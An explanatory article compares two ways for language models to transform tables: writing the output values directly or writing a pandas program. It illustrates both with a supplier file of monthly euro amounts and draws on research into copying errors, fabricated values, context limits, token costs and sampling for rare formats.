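# Generating code instead of data when language models transform tables

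## Two ways for a language model to transform a table

Table transformation turns one table into another with a different layout, format or content. Analysts usually have to do it before they can use data, because files from different sources seldom share the same columns, number formats or ways of marking missing entries. A large language model, a neural network that generates text, can do this work in two ways. In direct output, the model writes the values of the new table itself. It can instead write a transformation program, which is code in Python, SQL or a similar language that reads the source table and produces the new one when run. The choice affects how many values are wrong or missing and how large a table the method can handle.

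A table, in the definition of Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model for Table Processing*, is a grid of cells in which each column holds one attribute with its own data type and each row forms a record. Transformations of such grids fall into a few main kinds:

- Parsing and formatting change individual values and leave the layout alone, for example when phone numbers in several styles all have to follow one pattern.
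- Reshaping changes the layout, for example by turning one column per month into one row per month.
- Joining matches the rows of two tables through a shared key, such as a product code, and aggregating reduces many rows to one, such as a yearly total.
- Cleaning corrects errors, removes duplicates and deals with missing values.

Most practical jobs mix these. In *PrepBench* (2026), a benchmark built from the Preppin' Data Challenges, each task takes between 3 and 18 steps. Nearly half of the tasks need more than 100 lines of Python, and the longest solutions approach 300. The example below is an easy case because it needs only a few lines.

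### Tokens, context windows and fabricated values

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about four characters of English text by an OpenAI rule of thumb that PhyseaWiki quotes. A table has to become a sequence of tokens before a model can read it. The usual method, according to Lu and colleagues, is to write each row on its own line and put a separator such as "|" between the cells. Neighbouring cells in a column then end up a whole row apart in the text, and Lu and colleagues note that models trained mainly on sequential text struggle with this second dimension.

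The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one call. Current flagship Claude models accept up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The window holds the conversation so far plus whatever the model generates next, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains. If the model outputs the target table directly, the source and target tables must therefore both fit in the window.

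A model generates each token by estimating which continuation is likely. When it is partway through copying a table, the likely continuation is usually the correct value, but nothing in the procedure enforces this. The relevant form of hallucination here is a fabricated value, which is an output value that the source table and the requested transformation do not justify. If a supplier entered "n/a" for March and the new table shows 310, the 310 is fabricated, even if it looks plausible beside the neighbouring values.

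### The supplier file

Suppose a supplier sends a file with 20,000 products and one column for each month of 2025. The cells hold amounts in euros, stored as text, and whoever filled them in was not consistent. Three of the rows look like this, with April to November left out:

| product | 2025-01 | 2025-02 | 2025-03 | … | 2025-12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P00001 | 1,204.50 | € 310 | n/a | … | 415.00 |
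| P00002 | € 88.20 | 92 | € 1,040 | … | n/a |
| P00003 | n/a | n/a | 17.50 | … | 23 |

The job requires both reshaping and parsing. The target table should have one row per product and month, with the amount as a number and an empty cell where the supplier gave none. Each source row becomes twelve target rows, so the result has 20,000 × 12 = 240,000 rows.

For direct output, the user gives the model the source rows and the request, and the model writes out the new table:

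```
product,month,amount
P00001,2025-01,1204.5
P00001,2025-02,310.0
P00001,2025-03,
...
P00001,2025-12,415.0
P00002,2025-01,88.2
```

For each line, the model must find the right cell, remove the comma or euro sign, and copy the remaining digits. Three products require 36 lines, which a reader can check by eye. The full file requires 240,000 lines, and the model could skip or alter a value in any of them. At roughly four characters per token, those lines come to more than a million tokens.

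A transformation program for the same job can be short. This one uses pandas, a Python library for working with tables:

```python
import pandas as pd

wide = pd.read_csv("supplier_2025.csv", dtype=str,
                   keep_default_na=False, na_values=["n/a"])
long = wide.melt(id_vars="product", var_name="month", value_name="amount")
long["amount"] = long["amount"].str.replace(r"[€,\s]", "", regex=True)
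long["amount"] = pd.to_numeric(long["amount"], errors="raise")
long = long.sort_values(["product", "month"])
long.to_csv("supplier_2025_long.csv", index=False)
```

The first line loads pandas. `read_csv` then opens the supplier's file, and `dtype=str` keeps every cell as text so that pandas doesn't infer number formats. The next two settings make "n/a" the only missing-value marker. Without them, pandas would also treat strings such as "NA" and "null" as missing, and one of these might be a real product code.

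`melt` keeps the `product` column and stacks the twelve month columns into a new `amount` column, with each amount's old column heading beside it in a new `month` column. The table now has its 240,000 rows, but the amounts are still text. The `str.replace` line deletes euro signs, commas and spaces, which turns "1,204.50" into "1204.50" and "€ 310" into "310". `to_numeric` then converts the text into numbers. Because of `errors="raise"`, it stops with an error message if it cannot convert a value, such as "on request". The last two lines put each product's months together and save the result.

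The program is about 450 characters long, and it would be the same length for 20 million products. More importantly, the model never writes the number 1204.5. The model writes only the rule, and pandas reads the value from the source file and writes it to the target file.

### Programming by example

Generating programs instead of data predates language models. In programming by example, a user supplies a few inputs with the desired outputs, and an algorithm searches for a program that reproduces them. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, described a small language for such programs, with operations for extracting substrings, joining them, repeating a step and choosing between cases. Choosing between cases lets one program handle a column in mixed formats. One of Gulwani's programs extracts the month from "01/21/2001", "22.02.2002"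 and "2003-23-03" by checking which separator the date contains.

A few examples rarely determine a single program. Gulwani recounts an exchange on an Excel help forum in which a user wanted to extract codes such as "865-000-0000" from longer strings. An expert first proposed taking the twelve characters after the first "]", which matched the user's examples but failed on a row without a bracket. The next attempt took the characters around the first hyphen, but failed on a row with the name "GEDA-MARY" in front of the code. All three programs agreed on the first example, but only the last, which searched for the whole pattern of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens, worked on the user's sheet.

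Microsoft built the technique into Excel 2013 as Flash Fill. The user types the desired result for a row or so, and Flash Fill generates a very large number of candidate programs, ranks them with machine learning and runs the best one on the remaining rows. In *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, Gantenbein reports Gulwani's example of how this can go wrong. If the user turns "Rick Rashid" into "Rashid, R.", the initial could come from either the first name or the surname.

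Layout came next. Harris and Gulwani, in *Spreadsheet Table Transformations from Examples*, extended the approach from strings to whole tables, and their opening example is almost exactly the supplier problem. A forum user had a grid with one row per person, one column per test and a date in each cell, and wanted one row per date. From a grid of three people and three tests, the algorithm inferred a program that works as follows:

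1. Go through the cells row by row and select every non-empty cell outside the first row and the first column. These dates become the third column of the output.
2. For each selected date, fetch the cell in the same row and the first column, which holds the person's name.
3. For each selected date, fetch the cell in the same column and the first row, which holds the name of the test.

The user could then run the program on the full table. Harris and Gulwani's algorithm found programs within seconds for more than 50 transformations from Excel forums. Their forum user wanted no row for an empty cell, while the supplier target keeps the row and leaves the amount blank. Both are reasonable readings of "one row per month", so someone has to state which applies, whether an algorithm or a language model writes the program.

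### Handing the calculation to an interpreter

Language models made it possible to describe the task in words and get back a program in a general-purpose language such as Python. Two papers from November 2022 set out the division of labour that later systems rely on, though both were about arithmetic and reasoning questions, not producing new tables. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model translate each question into Python code, which a Python interpreter then ran to calculate the answer. They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in prose and does the calculations itself.

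On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's Codex model solved 65.6% with chain-of-thought and 72.0% with PAL. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, chain-of-thought fell to a little over 20% and PAL to about 61%. In 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, the prose reasoning was nearly the same with large numbers as with small ones, which suggests that the main weakness was arithmetic. PAL's benefit came from executing the code, since the model solved only 23.2% when it had to write the program and work out the result without an interpreter.

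It also depended on the model's skill at coding. With an older model that wrote poor code, chain-of-thought did better than PAL.

Gao and colleagues write that the method's final answer is "guaranteed to be accurate, given the correctly predicted programmatic steps". An interpreter will also run a wrong program, so the answer is right only if the program is right. Suppose some cells in the supplier file follow the continental European style, "1.204,50". The program above deletes the comma and reads what remains as 1.2045. This is a silent error, meaning wrong or missing output that raises no error message.

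Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) arrived at nearly the same method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They argued that if a model gets each addition right with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent, its chance of doing 50 additions without a mistake is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, while a Python loop does them exactly. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports that combine tables with text, using a program instead of chain-of-thought raised Codex's accuracy from 40.4% to 64.5%, and that of the stronger GPT-4 from 58.2% to 74.0%.

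Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on another financial test, TAT-QA. In 47% of them the model had put the wrong values into the program's variables, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. They judged the other 5% to be correct after all. The model could pick the wrong values because it read the table as text and typed the numbers it needed into the code. A transformation program that opens the file itself, as the supplier program does, doesn't require the model to retype values, but it can still refer to the wrong column or use the wrong logic.

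### Code interpreters in chat products and agents

In 2022 a researcher had to connect the model to the interpreter, but chat products soon did this for their users. OpenAI noted in *ChatGPT plugins* (March 2023) that a language model can only produce text, so another process has to carry out any instructions in that text. OpenAI supplied a code interpreter, which runs the Python the model writes in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files, network and other resources. Users could upload a file and download the result, and OpenAI listed conversion between file formats among the main uses. The tool reached ChatGPT's paying subscribers as a beta in July 2023, according to Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023).

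The tool now lets a model rewrite code that fails to run and try again until it runs, according to *Code Interpreter*, OpenAI's current documentation for developers. This loop would not catch the supplier program's misreading of "1.204,50", because that program runs without an error. Agents, systems in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps with tools, extend the loop to longer jobs. The survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026) describes data-cleaning agents that identify quality problems in a table, plan a sequence of repairs and call external tools to make them.

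A model with access to an interpreter may still use either method. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* provides a sandbox with pandas already installed, and its documentation lists data analysis and file parsing among the requests for which Claude runs code. Claude answers simple unit conversions and translations directly. For a borderline request, such as transforming a short table pasted into the chat, the user can explicitly ask for code.

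## How values are lost or invented when the model writes the table itself

When a model writes the supplier table directly, it has to keep its place in the source file for 240,000 lines. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* that a language model has no counter to mark the current row, as a program would. At every token it has to infer from the text so far which values it has already written and which one comes next. Researchers have studied this step with tasks that need little or no conversion, so almost every error is a failure to find or copy a value.

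### Matching context instead of position

A model could find the next value by position, fetching the 42nd value after writing the 41st. It could also use context, searching the source for the last few tokens it wrote and copying whatever follows them. Matching by context works as long as each short run of tokens occurs only once in the source. In the supplier file, two "n/a" cells in a row may occur in thousands of places, with a different value after them each time.

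Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-plus in June 2026. In one task, which is close to a table transformation, the model received 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements and had to return them as a Python list. An answer counted as correct only if every number matched. Every model failed on a substantial share of the inputs, both in this task and in a second one that used strings of only two symbols. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew, often to well below 50%.

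Wen and colleagues chose repetitive inputs. Each list of measurements repeated a cycle of 2 to 10 values, like readings from a swinging pendulum, so the failure rates don't carry over to an ordinary column of prices. In a further test, they built strings of 1,000 tokens by repeating a short block and then changing some tokens at random. The models copied a string correctly less often when more of its blocks stayed intact, which confirmed that repetition was the difficulty. The settings may also have lowered the scores, since Gemini did little reasoning before answering, and DeepSeek and Qwen did none.

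Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) added random text as a comparison in *Copying Under Repetition*. The models they tested, again including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, copied random letters almost perfectly, but often wrote too many or too few when copying long runs of the same letter. One common tokenizer turns 300 copies of the letter b into 75 identical tokens, and nothing near any one token shows how many came before it. Neither study tested the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models.

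A model's reliance on context comes partly from its training. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, cannot copy every string of up to five symbols, even when there are only two distinct symbols, if it has one layer and a standard way of encoding position. Two layers are enough, and commercial models have many more, so training seems to steer them towards a mixture of both methods. Wen and colleagues found signs of both in the small models they trained.

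They then changed the encoding so that each token carries a row number and a column number, like a cell in a spreadsheet. They trained two versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. On strings of 4,000 tokens, the version with row and column numbers copied 92% correctly, and the standard version copied none correctly.

Finding the right row is easier in the supplier table than in these tests, because each output line starts with a product code that occurs in only one source row. Matching by context therefore leads to the right row. The risk remains within the row, for instance when a product has "n/a" in five months of the year and the model has to keep count of those entries.

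Models also make copying errors in text that wasn't chosen for being repetitive. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce clauses from contracts, passages from scientific articles and pieces of Python code. The models made frequent errors. In the contract and article tasks, they also had to find the requested passage, so some failures may come from selecting the wrong passage rather than miscopying the right one. An add-on that controls when copying starts and stops raised the average share of exact results by about 35% in relative terms across these tasks and one with random strings.

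In the copying errors, the model either wrote a plausible but wrong token partway through or kept writing past the end of the passage. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, the researchers compared the score of the correct token with that of the highest-scoring wrong token. The correct token usually scored much higher, and the errors clustered where the two scores were close. This fits the account of fabricated values as likely continuations, in which the model writes the wrong amount when that amount scores slightly higher than the right one.

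### Taking a value from the wrong row or column

To look up a value in a table, the model has to find the right entry among many similar ones. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) examined how models pick one item from a list of similar ones. They gave models lists of statements such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. To see how a model found the answer, they copied its internal state while it processed one text, inserted that state while it processed another, and observed which answer it gave.

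In lists of twenty statements, position determined the answer at the beginning and the end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the model relied more on the words themselves. Answers there that no single mechanism explained tended to come from neighbouring positions in the list. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. If it holds for tables, a model is more likely to get a value wrong in the middle of a long file than at either end, and the wrong value will often come from a nearby row.

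Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, counted how often this kind of slip occurs when models answer questions about tables. Their term is data referencing error, and it covers both citing a wrong value and leaving out a value that the question requires. In one of their examples, the model took an entry from the "Organization" column for the name of an award. In another, it listed every row of a table except the one for 23 October. The main results are for WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables from Wikipedia:

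| Model and setting | Answers with at least one data referencing error |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, with a warning not to omit or miscite anything | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the table in CSV format instead of JSON | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.5% |

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did the counting and was given the correct answer to each question. A manual inspection found it about 93% accurate. The difference between 14.0% and 12.5% is small compared with its error rate, so the warning may have had no effect. The much larger differences between models are more reliable. All of these models are modest by current standards, so we can infer little about the best models from these rates.

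Almost half of Qwen3-8B's answers with such an error still reached the right conclusion, because the error affected a value that the conclusion didn't depend on. When a model writes the target table directly, an error in any cell is an error in the result, and somebody may use that cell.

When a model reshapes a table, it can also read a value correctly but put it in the wrong place. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models a flat list of 48 records and asked for the same records in nested JSON, a text format that can group students under classes and classes under schools. The list contained everything the models needed, and a simple program could have produced the answer. Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% of them in the right place. Most of its misplaced records fell outside the intended structure because it had closed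 a group too early. Other models more often put a record in the wrong group, such as listing a class 1 student under class 2.

Collecting scattered records caused most of the difficulty. When the researchers sorted the input into the order of the output, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 0 to 24 correct results in 24 attempts. Two larger models got 20 and 23 out of 24 right on the unsorted lists, but each solved only 12 in a version with a deeper and narrower hierarchy.

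The supplier job keeps the products in their original order. If the target table were sorted by month first, the model would have to collect the January amount from each of 20,000 rows before moving on to February, which is the kind of regrouping that caused these errors.

A formatting error can also move values into the wrong columns. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) describes a model that wrote the amount "20,590.90" into a CSV file, where commas separate the columns. The amount split into "20" and "590.90", and everything after it in that row shifted by one column. The paper presents this as a common failure in CSV output. The supplier's "1,204.50" could split the same way if the model didn't remove the comma.

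### Leaving out rows and stopping early

Omissions are harder to notice than wrong values because nothing on the page looks odd. In the JSON experiment, one model dropped whole records from the first fifth of the input 4.3 times as often as from the rest, and another did so 2.9 times as often. The order was random, so the cause was the records' position and not their content.

Haque and colleagues studied longer lists. They gave 11 open models, from 3 to 236 billion parameters, a list of numbers such as 56745205.12641613782888039275 and asked for Python code containing every number. They ran two batches with different prompts, each with 1,100 runs at each list length. A run was perfect if the code contained all the numbers exactly as given.

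| Numbers in the list | Perfect runs, first batch | Perfect runs, second batch | Average share of numbers found, both batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44.1% | 38.6% | 63.5% |
| 300 | 0% | 0% | 15.7% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 7.1% |

The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied all 100 numbers in every run. With 300 numbers, it included 74% on average, and with 500 only 36%.

Haque and colleagues saw two kinds of failure in the long lists. Some outputs stopped after a good part of the numbers. At 500 numbers, the best runs of the two strongest models stopped at 271 and 259, which suggests a ceiling, perhaps a limit on output length. Other outputs looked like code but contained none of the numbers. These made up 45% of the runs at 300 numbers and 57% at 500. A limit on output length doesn't explain them, because it would have left the first numbers in place.

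The numbers were unusually long, with 28 digits each, and the models are weaker than current commercial ones, so the point where accuracy collapses will differ for other models and data. Still, success in a short trial did not predict success in a longer one here. Llama 3.2 3B copied all 100 numbers in 94.5% of its runs, but with 500 numbers it found 1% of them on average.

Newer models still miscount. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) had models write square matrices with one row and one column for every event in a story, so the correct row length was known. Of the rows GPT-6-Luna wrote with the wrong length, 87% were too short. The wrong-length rows from a DeepSeek model and a Gemini model were mostly too long. Some rows were missing because the output hit its limit or the model stopped early. All three models ran at medium reasoning effort.

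### Replacing an implausible input with a remembered fact

Information from a model's training can also conflict with the table. If a table dates a famous battle to the wrong century, the model may write the correct date instead. That date would still count as a fabricated value because it isn't in the source table.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested how often this happens. They collected facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and made copies with names, dates and places swapped for others of the same kind. Nine open-weight models then turned each set of facts into sentences. Another model, Kimi K3, rated the sentences' faithfulness to the input from 1 to 5.

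The altered facts scored only 0.049 points lower than the true ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the difference was 0.177, but its scores matched human ratings less closely. Telling the models to treat the input as authoritative, even where it looked wrong, had almost no effect.

In one case, the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the historical year, despite an instruction to preserve all values exactly. In another, the same model rejected 1848 as an album's release date because the singer had not yet been born.

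The models in this study were writing sentences, so it doesn't give an error rate for tables. It does suggest that conflicts between the input and a model's training data cause few errors compared with the model losing its place. Such conflicts are unlikely in the supplier file, because the amounts for P00001 probably don't appear in the training data. They are more likely in a table of historical dates or national populations.

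### How small error rates add up

Suppose the model gets 1 amount in 10,000 wrong, and that the errors are independent of each other. This rate is an assumption for the sake of the calculation. The supplier table has 240,000 amounts, so the expected number of errors is 240,000 ÷ 10,000 = 24. The chance of a table without any error is the chance of getting one amount right, multiplied by itself 240,000 times:

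0.9999²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00000000004

That is about 1 in 27 billion. Lower error rates change the picture only when they become very low:

| Errors per value | Expected errors in the table | Chance of a perfect table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 24 | 1 in 27 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 79% |

For a 99% chance of a perfect table, the model could afford only about one error in 24 million values.

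Real errors are not independent, and they can become more frequent as a table gets longer. If the error rate were constant, a longer list would contain more errors but the same share of correct values. In the experiment by Haque and colleagues, that share fell from 63% with 100 numbers to 7% with 500. Even if an output limit caused part of the drop, an error rate measured in a short test is likely to be too low for a long table.

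Errors also make further errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that models made more mistakes when the context already contained their own earlier ones. Larger models were no less prone to this, though reasoning before answering reduced it. Yang and colleagues noticed a similar pattern with tables. After a first wrong citation, the model often repeated it and relied more on its own text than on the table.

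On the other hand, errors that come in groups leave more of the table untouched. In the JSON experiment, 6,293 records moved to the wrong place with all their values. If each value had been misplaced independently, the expected number of such records would have been 0.06. If errors in the supplier table always affect all twelve amounts of a product, 24 expected errors amount to only two expected bad products, and the chance of a perfect table rises to e⁻², or about 14%. The tables with errors are then worse, because a whole product has the wrong amounts or is missing.

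### What changes when a program writes the values

A transformation program removes the step where these errors arise. Unless it draws random numbers or fetches other data, every value in its output comes from the input, an operation on the input or a constant in the code. If the March cell contains "n/a", the supplier program has no line that could turn it into 310. The program also applies the same rules to row 12,000 as to the first row, and it gives the same result each time it runs on the same file.

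A program can still produce wrong values, but its errors follow a rule. The supplier program, for example, misreads amounts written in the continental European style, turning "1.204,50" into 1.2045 and "88,20" into 8820. This mistake affects every cell in that style and no others, whereas errors in direct output are scattered over the table.

The difference matters most for checking. Someone who compares 1,000 random amounts with the source file has about a 10% chance of finding any of the 24 scattered errors from the calculation above. They would have to compare about 28,000 amounts for a 95% chance, and finding one error would be little help in locating the others.

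Suppose instead that a tenth of the amounts follow the continental style and the program misreads all of them. A random sample of 30 amounts has a 96% chance of including at least one misread amount. Sorting the column might be enough to reveal the error, since the misread amounts are a hundred times too large or a thousand times too small. Once the cause is clear, changing one line of the program corrects all of them.

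A systematic error can be worse. In the same example, it corrupts 24,000 amounts, whereas the direct output had 24 errors. A few scattered errors may hardly change a yearly total, but a wrong rule can distort every figure calculated from the table.

An error in the program may also leave no visible trace. If the supplier's file had both a net and a gross amount for each month, a program could read the gross column by mistake. Every value would then be a real amount for the right product and month, so none would look unusual. Someone checking a random sample would notice the mistake only if they knew which column the program should have read.

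Layout errors are systematic too. *AIDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, has a task that asks for a table with exactly three columns: child ID, indicator name and result. The model instead gave each indicator its own column, so the entire table had the wrong shape. A reader can spot this error from the column headings alone.

The advantage in checking shrinks when the affected cells are rare. If only three amounts in the file follow the continental style, the program misreads only those, and a random sample is even less likely to catch them than the 24 scattered errors. Reading the code helps more in this case, because a person who knows that some suppliers write decimals with a comma can see that the program has no rule for them. When the model writes the table directly, a person would have to read the 240,000 lines themselves.

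### When the data end up inside the program

All of this assumes that the program opens the source file. A model can also write code that contains the data:

```python
rows = [
    ("P00001", "2025-01", 1204.50),
    ("P00001", "2025-02", 310.00),
    ("P00001", "2025-03", None),
    ...
]
long = pd.DataFrame(rows, columns=["product", "month", "amount"])
```

This is Python, and it would run in the same sandbox as the earlier program. But the model wrote each amount token by token, as in direct output, so every error described above can occur in the list. Running the code doesn't check the constants against the supplier's file.

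The experiment by Haque and colleagues tested this kind of program. In one of the two batches, the code was supposed to add the numbers up. The best of all 2,200 runs with 300 numbers came from that batch and still left out 31 of them. Such a program can run without errors and print a sum, so anyone who checks only whether the code ran would take the result as correct. Using code can therefore make wrong figures seem more trustworthy.

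A model is more likely to embed the data in its program when the user pastes a table into the chat, because it has no file to open. Uploading the table as a file avoids the problem. Haque and colleagues likewise recommend using the model to plan the work and leaving exact copying to ordinary software, for example by keeping the values in an external data file.

Embedded data are usually easy to recognise from the length of the code. The version with the list grows by a line for every product and month, while the supplier program stays the same length however large the file is. Some constants do belong in a program, such as a list that translates forty department codes into names. The model also writes these token by token, so someone needs to check them against the original list, which a person can do by eye for forty entries.

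## How a program handles tables larger than the context window

The supplier program opens the source file itself, so the model that writes the program doesn't have to read the whole table. The model only needs to know the column names and the formats used for the amounts. A model that writes out the table directly faces three limits: how much it can read, how much it can write in one answer, and how well it uses a long input that fits.

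### Limits on reading and writing

Leading models now accept about a million tokens of input, but most can output far fewer in one answer. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens and outputs up to 128,000, according to OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same output limit for the Claude model released in September 2026. The Gemini 4 models output up to 65,536 tokens by default, according to the software vendor AI Toolbox.

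Gemini 4 Argon has a much higher output limit of 1,048,576 tokens, as 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* on the Chinese news site DoNews. However, the input, the model's reasoning and the answer must share one window of about that size.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Maximum in one answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 |
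| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | 65,536 by default, up to 1,048,576 |

When a model reshapes a table, it usually reaches the writing limit first. The target table is longer than the source because it repeats the product code and the month on every line.

### Using a long input that fits

A model may accept a long input and still make poor use of it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, measured this with GPT-5, which had a window of 272,000 tokens. They used three tasks and varied the length of the input:

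- In the first task, the model had to find one phrase or number in a large amount of unrelated text. The amount of relevant information stays the same however long the text is.
- The second, OOLONG, gave the model a long list of questions. It had to sort nearly all of them into categories by meaning and then combine the results, so the work grows in proportion to the input.
- The third, OOLONG-Pairs, asked about pairs of entries in such a list. The number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length.

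As inputs grew, GPT-5's accuracy fell faster on tasks that required more work. On OOLONG, it scored 44% with inputs of 131,000 tokens, less than half of its context window. On OOLONG-Pairs, with only 32,000 tokens, its F1 was 0.1 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of outputs that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the model found).

Reshaping a table resembles the second task because the model must use every row, and searching for duplicates resembles the third. A correct answer about one product's March amount is therefore weak evidence that a model can transform the whole file. GPT-5 is more than a year old and newer models probably score higher, but the work still grows in the same way.

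### Counting the tokens for the supplier file

Suppose a row of the supplier file has about 90 characters and a line of the target table about 22, including the line break. At four characters per token, the ratio Google's *Understand and count tokens* also gives for Gemini, the 20,000 source rows come to 450,000 tokens, which any of the three models can read. The 240,000 target lines come to 1.32 million tokens, which none of them can write in one answer. With a limit of 128,000 tokens per answer, the job takes at least eleven answers.

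This estimate may be too optimistic, since the rule of thumb applies to ordinary text. Suppose a tokenizer puts at most three digits into a token and gives each punctuation mark its own. The line `P00001,2025-01,1204.5` then takes 14 tokens, including the line break, instead of five or six. At that rate, the target table would need about 3.4 million tokens and 27 answers. The source file would grow by a similar factor and might no longer fit in the window.

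To write a program, the model needs much less. A summary of 60 tokens for each of the 13 columns and 50 sample rows come to about 1,900 tokens. The supplier program itself is only about 110 tokens long, but 300 leaves room for more formats. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Direct output | Program |
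|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 450,000 | about 2,000 |
| Tokens written | 1,320,000 | about 300 |
| Price | about $56 | about 3 cents |

These figures use the four-character rule and leave out any reasoning before the answer, which would raise both prices. They also assume that the model reads each row only once. If it received the full file for each of the eleven answers, reading alone would cost about $40. Some providers charge more for long inputs. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens.

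In general, the two token counts are roughly:

direct output ≈ r × (a + b)

program ≈ c × p + s × a + f × q

Here r is the number of source rows, a is the number of tokens in a source row, and b is the number of tokens in the lines the model writes for that row. For the program, c is the number of columns, p is the number of tokens that summarise each column, s is the number of sample rows, f is the number of distinct formats and operations, and q is the number of tokens of code for each format or operation.

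The second formula doesn't contain r, so the program would still cost a few cents if the supplier had 20 million products, while direct output would cost about $56,000. The value of f may grow somewhat with the table, because a larger file often comes from more people, who write amounts in more ways. The 300 tokens of code are about as long as the direct output for five products, and corrections add to the program's cost, so a very small table can be cheaper to write directly.

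A program's table size is limited by the computer's memory. Normally, pandas loads the whole file into memory, and 20 million products could exceed what a laptop has. It can instead read the file thousands of rows at a time. This works well for the supplier job because each product's twelve lines depend on only one source row.

### What the model sees instead of the table

A model that hasn't read the table still needs to know what is in it. Software can give it four kinds of information:

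- The schema lists the columns and their data types. For the supplier file, it consists of `product` and twelve months, all stored as text.
- A table profile is a short computed summary, which can include frequent values, the number of missing entries and the range of each column.
- Sample rows show complete records, including how the values in a row belong together.
- Search results contain only the rows that match a condition, such as all amounts without a decimal point.

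For the supplier file, the most useful part of a profile is a count of the formats. These lines replace every digit with a 9 and count the patterns that remain:

```python
raw = pd.read_csv("supplier_2025.csv", dtype=str, keep_default_na=False)
cells = raw.drop(columns="product").stack()
print(cells.str.replace(r"\d", "9", regex=True).value_counts())
```

The first line reads the file as text and keeps "n/a" visible. The second puts all 240,000 amounts into one long column. The third turns "415.00" into "999.99" and "€ 310" into "€ 999", then counts how often each pattern occurs. The result might begin and end like this:

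```
999.99      71302
€ 999       38115
n/a         21467
9,999.99    19840
...
99,99           2
9.999,99        1
```

The last two lines show the three amounts written in the continental European style, which the supplier program would misread. The code has checked every cell, but the model reads only a few dozen short lines. A profile limited to the most frequent values would have left out those two lines, so the profile should also include the rarest patterns.

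A profile of formats doesn't show what the values mean. If one product's amounts are in dollars without a currency sign, they have the same patterns as the euro amounts. The profile would list the pattern "9.999", but a value with that pattern, such as "1.204", could mean either a little over one euro or 1,204 euros. Other amounts for the same product may show which is meant, and if they don't, someone has to ask the supplier.

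### How a rare format escapes a sample

The simplest sample is the first few rows of the file, but it can mislead when the rows are ordered. If the supplier's Irish office entered the first 15,000 products and its German office entered the rest, the first fifty rows contain no German formats.

A random sample avoids this problem but can still miss a rare format. If a fraction p of the rows contains the format, a random sample of s rows misses it with a probability of about (1 − p)ˢ. For a format in 1% of the rows and a sample of 50, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The table gives the results for the supplier's 20,000 rows:

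| Rows with the format | Chance that 50 random rows miss it | Sample size for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (10%) | 0.5% | about 30 |
| 200 (1%) | 60% | about 300 |
| 20 (0.1%) | 95% | about 2,800 |
| 3 | 99% | about 12,600 |

A larger sample helps with fairly common formats, but to see the rarest ones the model would have to read more than half the file. It can read fewer rows if the program chooses them by format. The program can first count the patterns and then show the model one row for each, so that the three continental amounts appear next to the common ones.

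A search can do something similar when there are too many patterns to list. The model describes the formats it knows, and the code returns every cell that fits none of them. The search finds "88,20" even if nobody anticipated the continental style, because the amount doesn't fit the rules for commas and decimal points. The description must be strict, since a rule that accepts any mixture of digits, commas and points would also accept "88,20".

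### Spreadsheets that are not simple grids

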